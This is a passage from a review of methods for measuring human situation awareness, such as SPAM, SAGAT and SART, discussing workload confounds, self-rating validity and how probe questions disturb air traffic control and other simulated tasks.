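The size of this bias depends on how long people wait before accepting a question. Durso's controllers picked up after about 10 seconds on average, which is long enough to finish a radio exchange but usually not to get past a rush of traffic, so the bias there is probably modest. It could be large in an experiment that lets people wait for minutes or drops the questions they never accept.

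One partial remedy is to log how busy the situation was when the phone rang and when the person picked up, and check whether the questions moved to quieter moments. Another is to add the time taken to pick up to the time taken to answer, which would stop people from gaining by waiting but would mix workload back into the score. The experimenter should also mark each answer against the situation at the moment of asking, since the aircraft that was lower when the phone rang may have climbed by the time the controller picks up.

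### Attempts to separate awareness from workload

SPAM tries to separate the effects of workload and awareness by measuring the time to accept a question separately from the time to answer it. If this works, the time to accept should rise with workload, while the time to answer should rise with workload only if awareness has fallen.

There is some evidence for the first part. Strybel's pilots rated their workload after each run on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task was. Pilots took longer to accept questions in runs they rated as more demanding. The correlation was .32, so the ratings accounted for about 10% of the variation in the time to accept. This figure comes from 52 runs by only 13 pilots, so it is less certain than it would be with 52 different people. The ratings may also have been a weak measure of workload, since they did not differ significantly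 between the easy and hard runs, even though the pilots' speed varied much more in the hard runs.

The 1999 study also suggests that a long time to accept can be a sign of a careful controller as well as a busy one. Controllers who took longer to answer the phone had caught more of the errors the experimenters had planted in an earlier scenario. Durso and colleagues suggest that these controllers concentrated more on the present traffic and were reluctant to turn away from it.

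In *Use of Real-Time Probes for Measuring Situation Awareness*, Jones and Endsley (2004) asked people spoken questions as they worked and compared the results with SAGAT scores and workload. The accuracy and speed of the answers both correlated weakly but significantly with SAGAT, which suggests that the questions measured some awareness. Jones and Endsley also found correlations with workload, which could mean either that workload contaminated the scores or that heavy workload made people less aware.

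Comparing the same people's answers to different questions avoids part of the problem. Loft, Morrell and Huf (2013), in *Using the situation present assessment method to measure situation awareness*, did this with a simulated submarine task. Participants tracked vessels on a display and decided whether to engage enemy vessels, following rules about when a torpedo would have a clear path. The researchers based the simulation and the questions on a goal-directed task analysis with expert submariners. Participants answered questions about the future more slowly and less accurately than questions about the present.

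Differences in how busy each person was cannot easily explain this gap, because the same people answered both kinds of question. They were also less accurate about the future, so they probably weren't just taking more care over those questions. But questions about the future may take longer to work out, however well someone knows the situation. Durso's controllers answered both kinds at about the same speed, perhaps because projecting where aircraft will go is routine after two decades in the job. Comparing the two kinds of question therefore reduces the problem of workload, but the questions may differ in difficulty. An experimenter can draw safer conclusions by comparing answers to the same question under two designs.

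*Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control* (Michailovs, Pond and colleagues, 2019) compared two designs for a simulated submarine control room. In one, each console mostly showed information from its own sensor, so operators had to ask each other for the rest. In the other, the consoles showed operators the information they needed, whatever its source. The first study included sixteen teams of six novices and one team of six experts. With the integrated consoles, operators had better situation awareness, as measured by SPAM, and reported less mental effort.

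The integrated consoles could have produced this result by keeping people better informed, or by giving them more time to deal with questions without changing their awareness. A second study, with 16 teams of five novices and a heavier task load, added a detection response task, in which people respond to a simple recurring signal while they work. Slower or missed responses indicate that they have less attention to spare. The awareness result appeared again, but some of the earlier findings on rated workload and team performance did not.

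That is mildly encouraging for SPAM, because a score that reflected only how busy people felt should have been as unstable as their ratings. However, performance on the detection task also differed between the two designs, so workload had changed along with awareness. Measuring workload separately did not show how much of the change in SPAM scores it explained. Finding that out would require comparing answer times at moments when people were equally quick on the detection task.

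### Whether awareness and workload really move together

Defenders of SPAM can reply that, since heavy workload can reduce awareness, a measure that never moved with workload would be suspicious.

Awareness fell by 20% in the 2024 study of unmanned vehicles by Endsley and colleagues, which supports the general point, but participants differed widely. The researchers measured workload through participants' own ratings and their performance on a secondary task. Awareness correlated with only one of these measures for half of the participants, with neither for another 30%, and with both for the remaining 20% or so.

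How to interpret a link between workload and awareness depends on how a study scores awareness. If people answer fewer questions correctly during a freeze as workload rises, they have probably lost track of something, and the link is real. If they only take longer to answer while they work, as in SPAM, they may be slower because they are busy rather than less aware. A 20% fall in measured awareness would be good evidence that workload reduces awareness in the first case. In the second, treating it as evidence would assume that slower answers mean lower awareness, which is the point in dispute.

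Accuracy does sometimes fall as workload rises. In the computer-display experiment in *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* (2026), 16 people with relatively high workload ratings were significantly less accurate on a comprehension task than 14 people with lower ratings. Slow but correct answers would not explain this difference. However, the experimenters grouped people by how demanding they found the work, and some may have found it more demanding because they did not understand what they were seeing.

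Even if the reply is right, it does not explain any particular slow answer. Analysts sometimes try to separate workload from awareness by statistically removing the part of the answer times that workload ratings predict. But if heavy workload made people lose track of the situation, this correction also removes some of the loss of awareness that the study set out to find. Without the correction, slow answers caused by workload alone may be mistaken for poor awareness. Because individuals differed in the 2024 study, a correction that suits the average person would also be wrong for many others.

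An experiment could separate situation awareness from workload more cleanly by changing workload only after people have formed their picture of the situation. Two groups would handle the same traffic for ten minutes, and one would start mental arithmetic just as the question arrived. Both groups should know about the same amount at that point, so if the group doing arithmetic answered more slowly, the extra delay would be due to workload. The size of that delay would give experimenters some idea of how large a difference in ordinary SPAM scores could come from workload alone.

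### Other real-time probes

Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organization, based its SASHA method on SPAM. In the live version of SASHA, an expert questions controllers while they work. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) describes how experts using real-time probes prepare the questions before or during the task and record both the answers and the response times.

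Writing questions during the session lets the expert ask about what is happening at that moment, which is useful when nobody can predict how the session will go. It is also difficult, because the expert has to follow the traffic, think of a fair question, work out the right answer and time the reply, all within a few moments. Nguyen and colleagues point out that measuring a team this way takes several experts. Improvised questions also make response times harder to compare, since one controller may get an easy question and another a hard one. Durso and colleagues avoided this by choosing the questions, the wrong alternatives and the timing in advance with an expert's help.

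A confederate, someone secretly working with the experimenter, can also ask the question as part of the job. A copilot might ask the pilot which aircraft they are following, or a caller from a neighbouring sector might ask a controller whether two flights will conflict. Such questions sound like ordinary work, although that does not necessarily mean they disturb it less. They can also be used outside a simulator, where freezing the task would be impractical or dangerous.

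The drawback is that colleagues don't usually check whether someone is ready before asking a question. Without that step, the experimenter can record only the time from the question to the answer, which includes any delay while the person finishes what they were doing. If the confederate first asks something like "Have you got a moment?", the experimenter can time the reply to measure that delay separately.

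## SART and other self-ratings

With a self-rating, people usually finish the task and then rate how aware they were. The experimenter doesn't have to freeze a simulator, interrupt a busy controller or work out the right answers. The best-known self-rating scale is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor developed at Farnborough in England and published in 1990.

### Items taken from aircrew

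Taylor explained SART's origins in a chapter of the 1995 proceedings that Garland and Endsley edited. Aircrew had introduced the term "situational awareness" to describe a problem with advanced aircraft systems, and it had no formal basis in psychology. Taylor therefore used a repertory grid to learn what aircrew meant by it. In this interview method, people compare several cases and explain how some resemble each other and differ from the rest, so the dimensions come from the interviewees rather than the interviewer.

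Taylor asked aircrew to consider descriptions of tactical flight situations. Their answers produced ten dimensions in three groups: the demand the situation places on attention, the person's supply of attention, and the person's understanding of the situation. People usually rate each dimension from 1 (low) to 7 (high).

| Group | Item | What the person rates |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Instability | How likely the situation is to change suddenly |
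| Demand | Complexity | How complicated it is |
| Demand | Variability | How many factors are changing |
| Supply | Arousal | How alert and ready to act they are |
| Supply | Concentration | How hard they are concentrating |
| Supply | Division of attention | How widely they are spreading their attention |
| Supply | Spare mental capacity | How much capacity they have left for anything new |
| Understanding | Information quantity | How much information they received and understood |
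| Understanding | Information quality | How accurate and valuable that information was |
| Understanding | Familiarity | How much relevant experience and knowledge they have |

SART's items don't mention aircraft, so researchers can use the same form for very different jobs. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), 31 people steered a simulated swarm of 20 robots around hazards and filled in SART after each task. To use SAGAT, the researchers had to analyse the task and write queries specific to it.

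The general wording can also be hard to interpret. The version of the form in the Inclusive Interaction Lab's *Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART)* uses "straightforward" to describe the low end of both instability and complexity, so a person facing a simple situation that could change at any moment has no obvious answer to the instability question. Taylor acknowledged complaints about the lack of plain English but thought the general wording had allowed SART to spread beyond aviation.

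### What the formula does with workload

The usual overall score is

SA = U − (D − S)

where U, D and S are the totals for understanding, demand and supply. Understanding and demand have three items each, so their totals run from 3 to 21. Supply has four, so its total runs from 4 to 28. The highest possible score is 21 − (3 − 28) = 46, and the lowest is 3 − (21 − 4) = −14.

Suppose a controller's ratings add up to 15 for understanding and 18 for supply. In light traffic the controller rates demand at 9, which gives a score of 15 − (9 − 18) = 24. In heavier traffic demand rises to 18, and the score falls to 15 − (18 − 18) = 15. The controller reports understanding the situation just as well as before, but the score is nine points lower because the formula subtracts demand, which makes workload part of the score.

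SART also gives attention more weight than understanding. Of the 60 points in the score's range, understanding accounts for 18, demand on attention for 18 and supply of attention for 24. Someone who gives the lowest possible ratings for understanding can still score 28 if demand is at its minimum and supply at its maximum, while someone who gives the highest can score as little as 4 if those are reversed.

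Endsley and other critics regarded SART's workload items as a flaw. Taylor replied that awareness depends mainly on knowing the important relationships in a situation, but that people need enough attention to keep this knowledge up to date. Taylor therefore argued that the score should depend partly on how much attention people have to spare, rising when they have more and falling when they have too little. Taylor also thought it circular to define situation awareness narrowly as knowledge and then accept only evidence that fits the definition.

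This is a reasonable account of what produces awareness, but it is not a strong reason for combining the causes and the result in one score. If heavy traffic makes a controller lose track of aircraft, the understanding ratings should already fall, so subtracting demand counts the same loss twice. A better reason to keep the demand items is that people may not notice their understanding slipping. A controller who can't say what they missed can often still say that they were swamped, which is a useful warning. Reporting the three totals separately keeps that warning without treating it as a measurement of awareness.

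The supply items complicate the score further because people tend to concentrate harder when a task gets harder. If the controller's supply total had risen from 18 to 24 in the heavier traffic, the score would have been 21 instead of 15. A large enough increase in effort could even raise the score as the work became more demanding. This may be why Moens and colleagues report a positive correlation between SART and workload ratings on the NASA Task Load Index, although one would expect a negative correlation because SART subtracts demand.

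Taylor accepted that the formula might also fail when demand is very low. This is a weakness in measuring awareness under automation, because someone who monitors an autopilot for hours may get bored and let their attention wander, but still report a stable, simple situation and plenty of spare capacity, which raises the score.

Published scores are not always comparable either, because some researchers add up the ratings while others, like Taylor in the 1995 chapter, average them within each group. The choice can change who scores higher, as with these two invented controllers.

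| | U | D | S | Score from totals | Score from averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 18 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 7 |
| Controller B | 12 | 9 | 23 | 26 | 6.75 |

Controller B scores higher when the ratings are totalled because supply has an extra item. Averaging the ratings within each group gives the three groups equal weight, and Controller A then scores higher because of better understanding. Taylor suggested that weighting the groups to suit the situation and the person might make the score more sensitive, though this would make studies even harder to compare.

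### Shorter forms, CARS and MARS

In the three-item form, people rate demand, supply and understanding directly. Bolton and Bass (2009) describe a version with 100-point scales and the same formula, so scores can run from about −100 to 200. The aviation guide *Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART)* describes a 14-item form that combines the ten items, the three overall ratings and one plain question about how good the person's awareness is.

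The short form is quicker, but its results are harder to act on. Taylor distinguished the information a situation provides, which designers can improve, from the familiarity a person brings to it, which comes from training and experience. The short form combines the two in a single rating of understanding. Even the ten-item form doesn't show which information was missing. A controller may rate information quality 3 because the altitudes were out of date or because the radio was unclear, so the designer has to ask the controller which it was.

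Taylor later developed a companion scale, CC-SART, to examine understanding more closely. SART's items came from people thinking about flight situations, but CC-SART's came from people who had just performed a task. Thirty people who were not aircrew worked on a simplified flying task and described what made its displays easy or hard to use. Taylor's team reduced the resulting 56 dimensions to ten, including naturalness, confusability and familiarity. CC-SART therefore measures how well a display suits the way people think, which may help awareness but is not the same thing.

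The Crew Awareness Rating Scale, or CARS, follows Endsley's three levels more closely than SART does. McGuinness and Foy (2000) introduced it in *A Subjective Measure of SA*, with two sets of four questions. In one set, people rate how well they could pick out the relevant information, understand it, anticipate what would happen and see how to achieve their goals. In the other, they rate how much mental effort each of these took. A pilot can therefore report that understanding everything was exhausting without lowering the rating for understanding.

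The Mission Awareness Rating Scale, or MARS, adapts these questions to military missions. In *Assessing Situation Awareness in Field Training Exercises*, Matthews and Beal tried it with eight platoons of US Military Academy cadets during an infantry exercise. Each platoon leader and one squad leader per platoon rated their own awareness and workload, while infantry experts rated the same leaders on a separate scale. Matthews and Beal thought both scales showed promise. The experts' ratings are a useful second opinion, but observers have to infer what a leader knows from what the leader does.

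CARS and MARS avoid the main problem with SART's formula, but they still have the more serious problem of relying on people to judge their own awareness.

### Awareness or confidence

Endsley argued in 1995 that self-ratings most likely measure how confident people are in their awareness. People can't account for what they don't know they missed. In some of the Atlanta replays, controllers left one of the conflicting aircraft off their maps. A controller who never noticed that aircraft would have had no reason to give a low rating because of it. Similarly, an operator may rate the information as plentiful without knowing that the designer left some off the display.

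Experts can instead underrate their situation awareness. They use some information so automatically that they may not realize they are using it, so they leave it out when judging how much they knew.

Some of the evidence Moens and colleagues collected supports Endsley's interpretation. Self-ratings correlate with confidence, but usually correlate weakly or not at all with correct answers to queries. In one study that also used QUASA, people with higher SART scores were more confident in their answers but less accurate. This result is hard to reconcile with SART as a measure of what people know, though a single study can't establish that confident people generally know less.

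Self-ratings also tend to depend on how well the task went, a problem known as outcome bias. Suppose two controllers both fail to notice that two aircraft are converging. In one simulation, a pilot happens to ask for a higher altitude and the aircraft pass safely. In the other, an alarm sounds. Both controllers knew the same amount until the alarm, but the one who heard it will probably rate their own awareness lower.

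That lower rating is the more accurate one, because the alarm revealed a gap that the lucky controller never discovered. But since only one controller learned of the gap, the two ratings can't be used to compare what the controllers knew beforehand. Taylor reported that SART scores accounted for about 30 to 40% of the variation in performance in an earlier study. Outcome bias may explain part of that relationship if people knew how well they had done when they filled in the form. Experimenters can reduce the problem by ending a scenario before its outcome is clear.

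A rating given at the end of a task also has to summarize the whole task. A controller who followed the traffic well for 28 minutes and lost track of it for two might reasonably give a high rating, even if those two minutes were the dangerous ones. Asking for ratings more often would help but would interrupt the task.

Taylor also linked SART to workload. He cited studies in which the demand and supply ratings changed with task difficulty and were associated with NASA Task Load Index ratings, while the understanding ratings were more closely associated with performance. Two of the 46 studies in *Understanding Workers’ Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, a review of work alongside collaborative robots, used SART to measure cognitive workload.

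*Investigating the validity of subjective workload rating (NASA TLX) and subjective situation awareness rating (SART)* (Braarud, 2021), from the Norwegian research institute IFE, examines the two questionnaires together for cognitively complex work with machines. Studying both makes sense because a SART score is of little use as evidence about awareness unless it adds information that the workload ratings don't already provide.

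Little is known about whether self-ratings are consistent. None of the reviews that Moens and colleagues collected reported evidence on SART's reliability, despite its popularity. A self-rating questionnaire for nursing students had a respectable Cronbach's alpha of .76, but consistent self-ratings can still be inaccurate.

### The case for asking anyway

Self-ratings are easy to collect and can be used where other methods can't. An experimenter can't blank the view of a platoon leader in the field, and asking a question over the radio might interfere with the exercise. In *Situation Awareness Measurement*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues reviewed 17 measures for military and emergency command, where people work together from different places and often can't stop. They found the existing methods inadequate for this and recommended combining several kinds.

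Self-ratings are also practical for changeable tasks, where nobody can say in advance what people will need to know. *Comparing Human Factors for Augmented Reality Supported Single-User and Collaborative Repair Operations* makes this point in a study of people repairing industrial robots, some of them in collaboration. The study used SART because it did not require freezing the work. Fair queries would be difficult to write for such a task, since the repair may take an unexpected turn that makes half of them irrelevant.

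None of this makes the ratings more accurate. In these settings, a low rating is probably more informative than a high one, because an operator who reports feeling lost gives the designer something to investigate, while one who reports full awareness may not have noticed the problem.

### Why confidence matters

Confidence is worth measuring in its own right because it affects what people do next. A controller who is sure of an aircraft's altitude will not look it up, while one who is unsure probably will. How well confidence guides these decisions depends on calibration, the match between people's confidence and their accuracy.

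Suppose two operators each answer 60 queries and state how likely each answer is to be right. Both say 60% for 20 answers, 80% for another 20 and 100% for the remaining 20.

| Stated confidence | Well-calibrated operator | Overconfident operator |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 of 20 right (60%) | 11 of 20 right (55%) |
| 80% | 16 of 20 right (80%) | 12 of 20 right (60%) |
| 100% | 20 of 20 right (100%) | 13 of 20 right (65%) |
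| Average 80% | 48 of 60 right (80%) | 36 of 60 right (60%) |

A self-rating alone would make the two operators look equally aware, because their average confidence is the same. Marking their answers would show that one knew more, but not that the other was wrong about a third of the time when certain. If both double-check every answer they aren't certain of, the well-calibrated operator will catch all 12 mistakes, while the overconfident one will leave seven uncorrected.

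Confidence ratings are more useful if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and good calibration on average doesn't guarantee this. A third operator might state 80% confidence for every answer and get 48 of the 60 right. The operator would be perfectly calibrated, but the ratings would give no idea which 12 answers to check. Adams-White, Wheatcroft and Jump (2018), in *Measuring decision accuracy and confidence*, examined whether confidence tracked accuracy in people acting as naval air defence operators under different task loads.

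Underconfidence also causes problems. An operator who keeps rechecking facts they already know has less time for the rest of the situation, and may take over from an automated system that was working properly. In most safety-critical jobs, though, skipping a necessary check does more harm than making an unnecessary one.

Arathi Sethumadhavan applied this reasoning to automation in *Knowing What You Know* (2011). As Moens and colleagues summarize the argument, people need to judge their own awareness accurately to monitor automation well and respond effectively when it fails. Someone supervising an automated system who overestimates how much they know will check it too rarely, and may discover their mistake only when the system fails and they have little time to catch up.

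In *Metacognitive Situation Awareness in Aviation*, Cuevas and Aguiar (2021) describe monitoring, evaluating and regulating one's own awareness as a skill. They asked seven experts in flying, air traffic control and aircraft maintenance how they do it. The experts' methods included briefings, checklists, scanning techniques and watching for fixation or complacency. Most of these help people stay aware without relying on them to sense that something is missing. That is probably an advantage, since a checklist also prompts pilots who feel certain they have missed nothing.

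SART is a poor tool for measuring calibration, because there is no correct SART score to compare with a person's own. One alternative is to have people judge something that the experimenter can check. For NASA and the US Army, Hart (1999) tried out a British tool that used the accuracy of people's ratings of their own performance as a measure of awareness. But a pilot may judge a landing accurately from how it ended without having understood the approach. QUASA allows a more direct comparison by asking people how confident they are in each answer to a query, but someone has to write and mark the queries, which SART doesn't require.

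## Whether asking questions disturbs the task

SART can't disturb the task, because people fill it in afterwards, but SAGAT and SPAM questions can.

### Three kinds of disturbance

Researchers use "intrusive" for three different effects. Questions may make people perform worse, increase their workload, or change what they know by drawing their attention to something they would otherwise have missed.

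These effects don't always go together. Suppose an experimenter asks a controller whether two aircraft will conflict, and the controller spends eight seconds checking and finds that they will. A pilot who was waiting for an instruction gets it eight seconds late, which is slightly worse performance. The controller may not feel any busier. But they now know about the conflict and will probably prevent it, so the question has improved their awareness and later performance. An experimenter who only counts conflicts at the end may conclude that asking did no harm.

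| Effect | How an experimenter could detect it | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Worse performance | Compare the moments after a question with the same moments in runs without questions | Averaging over the whole run |
| Higher workload | Collect ratings during the task | Collecting one rating at the end |
| Changed awareness | Check whether people handle events better after a question about them | Looking only for harm |

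Moens and colleagues found that reviews disagree about whether SAGAT is intrusive, probably because the reviewers meant different things by the word. Some looked at performance and workload, while others were concerned about changes in awareness or about stopping safety-critical work in real settings.

### What freezes do to performance

In 1995, Endsley published an experiment on whether the number and length of freezes affected how well pilots fought in an air combat simulation. She counted the enemy aircraft they shot down and the friendly ones they lost. Neither count changed significantly, even with three freezes in a trial or freezes of two minutes. Varying the freezes was a good idea, because any harm should increase with their number and length. But kills and losses are coarse measures, since a pilot can lose track of the situation for several seconds after a freeze and still win.

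Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, counted the studies that looked for harm to performance or workload. None of the 11 SAGAT studies found any, but 6 of the 15 SPAM studies did. If the two methods were equally likely to show harm, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that SPAM's live questions disturb people more than SAGAT's questions do, provided the two sets of studies were equally able to detect a disturbance.

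A small study that finds no effect from freezes is only weak evidence that they do no harm at all, because it can easily miss a real effect. Suppose twelve people each work with and without freezes. If the freezes do moderate harm, equal to half a standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores, the study has only about a 35% chance of detecting it. If the harm is slight, at a fifth of a standard deviation, the chance is about 10%.

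If each of the 11 studies had a 35% chance of detecting harm, the probability that all of them would miss it is below 1%. If each had a 10% chance, the probability that all would miss it is about 31%. So if the SAGAT studies were roughly this size, moderate harm is unlikely, but slight harm is still quite possible.

This calculation also assumes that every study compared freezes with uninterrupted work, and at least one did not. In an experiment by Strybel and colleagues, pilots had to keep their distance behind another aircraft. Their airspeed varied more in SPAM runs than in SAGAT runs, while their workload ratings did not differ significantly. Endsley's review counts this experiment as one in which SAGAT was harmless. But the pilots answered questions in every run, so the experiment compared SAGAT only with SPAM. They may have flown worse with SAGAT than they would have without any questions,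 or they may have flown better because the two freezes let them rest.

### Interruptions and reminders

Research on interruptions suggests that freezes probably have some effect on the task. *Measuring the after-effects of disruption on task performance* (2017) tested interruptions of 30 seconds to two minutes that, like SAGAT freezes, came at times people could not control. The interruptions significantly affected all three kinds of task: reading comprehension, visual search, and monitoring a situation. A SAGAT freeze may do less harm than many everyday interruptions, because the traffic stops until the controller returns and the queries keep the controller thinking about it.

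In 1991, Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued that stopping a simulation to ask about particular features of the situation is likely to disturb the awareness that the investigator wants to observe. Each query is a retrieval cue that helps people recall something they were not thinking about. For example, a controller asked about the weather may remember a storm that had played no part in their plans. They get credit for knowing about it, and they may start planning around it when the simulation resumes.

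In driving studies published in 2004, McGowan and Banbury used people's anticipation of hazards to distinguish the effect of interrupting drivers from the effect of redirecting their attention. The distinction matters because drivers might react more slowly for a few seconds after a freeze but watch more carefully for the hazards in the queries, which could leave their average performance unchanged.

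People also complain about interruptions. *The Effect of Situation Presence Assessment Method (SPAM) on Air Traffic Control* (Zhang, 2016) describes a study in which ten qualified controllers rated SAGAT as more intrusive than SPAM. Moens and colleagues cite a construction study that also found SPAM less intrusive. These findings are the opposite of Endsley's count, but both can be right, because a freeze is impossible to ignore, while a controller may hardly notice that a live question has delayed their next instruction. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to lost performance, though they matter if irritated participants stop making an effort.

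### Pausing the task and hiding the displays

One experiment varied stopping the task and hiding the displays separately, because a simple comparison of SAGAT and SPAM can't show which of the two causes a difference.

| | Displays visible | Displays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Task paused | Pausing alone | As in SAGAT |
| Task running | As in SPAM | Hiding alone |

Hiding the displays and leaving the task running each affected awareness scores and workload, and how much each interfered depended on the question. Making information harder to reach caused more trouble on questions about specific aircraft than on questions about the traffic in general. The experimenters concluded that operators look up many details on the screen instead of memorizing them.

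That conclusion is plausible, but it makes it harder to argue that hiding the displays is intrusive. Scores may fall because hiding the displays disrupts what people know, or because people can no longer look up an answer, in which case their awareness has not changed. Checking how well they handle the traffic once the displays return would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The experiment also suggests a method that combines parts of SAGAT and SPAM. An experimenter could pause the traffic, as in SAGAT, but leave the displays on and time the answers, as in SPAM. People would still get credit for knowing where to look, and their other work could no longer delay their answers. The pause would still interrupt the task, though, and the method would still need a simulator.

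### The seconds after a live question

Early evidence suggested that SPAM's questions did not disturb the task. In a 2006 experiment by Durso and colleagues, described by Zhang, novices played a simplified air traffic control game with and without questions, and three measures of performance did not differ significantly. Russell Pierce and colleagues later pointed out that all three had been slightly worse with questions, and ran their own experiments with the same game.

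A 2008 study found that live questions led to significantly longer delays in accepting new aircraft, fewer commands and fewer aircraft handled correctly. In one set of runs, novices issued about 202 commands and left new aircraft waiting for a total of about 3,500 seconds with live questions, compared with about 215 commands and about 2,500 seconds when they answered all the questions afterwards.

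In a 2012 study, Pierce counted the commands participants issued in each seven-second period from 21 seconds before the "Ready" signal to 21 seconds after it, and compared the counts with those for the same periods in runs without questions. Participants issued significantly fewer commands between 7 and 21 seconds after the signal. They also handled fewer aircraft correctly over the whole run, so they had not just postponed work and caught up later. Zhang reports that workload ratings did not differ, but Endsley's review lists the study as one in which workload rose.

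Zhang then tested 16 students who had taken an air traffic control course, using a much more realistic simulation. Each handled 14 aircraft for 15 minutes, once with four questions and once with none. They performed worse just after the questions than just before them, and worse than in the equivalent periods without questions. Workload ratings were slightly but not significantly higher. Zhang concluded that letting people say when they are ready may not be enough to prevent interference.

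*Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026) cites three other studies that found no such effect.

| Study | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pierce (2012) | Novices' commands just before and after a question | Fewer commands afterwards, and fewer aircraft handled correctly |
| Bacon and Strybel (2013) | Whether questions about coming events changed later awareness | No consistent effect |
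| Silva (2013) and Keeler (2015) | Traffic control, taking account of expertise or automation | No interference with performance |
| Zhang | Trained students' performance just before and after a question | Worse performance afterwards |

Bacon and Strybel's result is compatible with Pierce's, because a question can delay a command without changing what the person knows later. The conflict with Silva and Keeler is more substantial. Expertise may explain part of it, since an experienced controller can probably answer a simple question with less effort. But Zhang's students had some training and still performed worse, so the effect may disappear only with considerable expertise.

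The length of the period over which performance is measured also matters. Pierce's results suggest that each question affects 14 seconds of work, so six questions in a 20-minute run would affect 84 seconds, or 7% of the run. If people issued half their usual commands during those seconds, the total would fall by only 3.5%. A study that compares whole runs could easily miss that drop, although a delay of a few seconds might matter a great deal if two aircraft were converging.

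Workload ratings have the same weakness. Most of these studies asked people to rate the whole run on the NASA Task Load Index after it ended. Twenty students who tried both SAGAT and SPAM in one experiment reported extra workload, on a different rating scale, right after answering queries. Such a brief rise may barely affect someone's impression of a 15-minute task.

The way a question is delivered can also affect how much it disrupts the task. In a trial of SPAM in medical simulations, telephone calls tended to disrupt the flow of the scenario. Questions asked in person did not disrupt it, but participants found them hard to tell apart from the rest of the conversation. Sending the questions to a handheld device avoided the disruption. Air traffic controllers take calls as part of their job, so telephone questions may be less intrusive in a control room than in an operating theatre.

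### Fifty novices in five groups

*Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* also reports a new experiment that compared different kinds of live questions with no questions. Fifty psychology students with no experience of air traffic control managed two 16-minute scenarios in a simulated sector. Each scenario contained five planned conflicts, and students could change an aircraft's speed, altitude or direction to keep it clear of others.

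The researchers divided the students into five groups for the first scenario. One group got no questions, three groups each got questions about only one of perception, comprehension or projection, and the last group got a mixture of all three. An experimenter called every two minutes and asked three yes-or-no questions each time, 21 in all. In the second scenario, every group got the mixture. The traffic was the same as in the first scenario, but the researchers had flipped and rotated the map and changed the call signs, and the students believed it was new.

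The number of conflicts differed significantly between the groups. In the first scenario, the group without questions had the fewest. Among the others, conflicts increased with the level of the questions, and the projection group had the most. That group also took the longest to answer.

The most likely explanation is that harder questions kept students away from the traffic for longer. Across the experiment, students took an average of 6.8 seconds to start answering after hearing each question. Three questions therefore took up about 20 seconds of every two minutes, plus listening time. Students were slowest and least accurate on the third question in each call, with 84% correct compared with 89% on the first, perhaps because the traffic they had neglected needed attention by then.

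The second scenario fits this explanation. The comprehension and projection groups had significantly fewer conflicts than before, perhaps because they had practised or because the questions were easier on average. But the group that had started without questions had also practised, and it had slightly more conflicts once the calls began. The increase was not statistically significant (p = .09), though practice alone should have reduced conflicts.

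Students rated their workload every two minutes. The groups did not differ significantly in the first scenario, which the researchers saw as consistent with earlier studies. But with an average of ten people per group, differences between individuals could have hidden a moderate effect. Comparing the same people over time is more sensitive, and the researchers report that workload rose significantly in the first group when its questions began. One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the results and discussion both describe a rise. Because this group rated its workload throughout, even its first scenario was not completely free of interruption.

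The paper is also inconsistent about the time students took to answer the phone, which researchers usually treat as a sign of workload. The results section reports a significant correlation between answer time and workload, but the discussion describes the correlation as not significant. The experiment therefore can't be used as evidence for or against treating answer time as a sign of workload.

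The design probably made the interference larger than it would be in ordinary use. These novices answered questions at more than six times the rate of Durso's experienced controllers, who had answered six in 30 minutes. The calls also came on a fixed schedule, which students could learn. Some may have finished urgent work before the next call, and others may have put off decisions because they expected one, both of which random timing would have prevented.

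The researchers considered the interference small and concluded that SPAM is suitable for measuring awareness during air traffic control. That may be right for experienced controllers who get an occasional question. It is harder to accept for novices questioned at this pace, because the main task was to keep aircraft apart, and the students who answered the hardest questions were the worst at it.

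### When questions change what people watch

The same experiment tested whether questions have a lasting effect on awareness. If projection questions taught students to look ahead, the students who answered them should have had an advantage in the second scenario, but the number of conflicts in that scenario did not differ significantly between the groups. Bacon and Strybel had also found no consistent benefit from questions about coming events.

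The projection group still took longer to answer in the second scenario than the comprehension and mixed groups, though all the groups were now answering the same questions. The researchers suggest that these students had got into the habit of checking carefully and did so even for easy questions. This is a problem for SPAM, because longer response times normally count as poorer awareness. The earlier questions had made the projection group look less aware, though the groups did not differ significantly in how well they controlled the traffic.

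In other circumstances, questions may make people more attentive. Kim and Borst, in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, describe a tool for keeping air traffic controllers engaged when they mostly supervise. It shows a yes-or-no question and a countdown beside the radar screen, along with a running count of right and wrong answers to encourage the controller. SPAM gives no such feedback, but its questions could have a similar effect on someone who has little else to do.

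Whether questions help or hurt may therefore depend on how busy people are. A question takes a busy controller's attention away from the traffic, but it may bring a bored controller's attention back. An experimenter who compares manual control with automation could then underestimate how much awareness people lose when automation takes over, because measured awareness would be too low in the manual condition and too high in the automated one. Comparing each person's first answer with their later ones would give some indication of this, because no earlier question can have influenced the first. The experimenter would need to vary which question came first and when, or the later answers might differ because the traffic had changed.

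## Whether the questions measure memory or awareness

Even a question that disturbs nothing may measure the wrong thing. During a SAGAT freeze people answer from memory, and critics argue that remembering a situation is different from being aware of it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. SAGAT hides the displays while people answer.
2. With the displays hidden, people can give only answers that they recall or can work out from what they recall.
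3. Skilled people leave many facts on the display and look them up when they need them.
4. A wrong answer therefore need not mean that the person's awareness was poor.

Because SAGAT hides the displays, the answers must depend partly on memory. Researchers disagree about how often this makes a well-informed person answer a query incorrectly. A controller may have known an aircraft's speed but forgotten it before reaching the question, or may never have memorized it because it was on the screen. Asking sooner would reduce forgetting, but it wouldn't help with facts the controller never tried to remember. Endsley's replies address forgetting much better than they address facts that were never memorized.

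### How well answers last during a freeze

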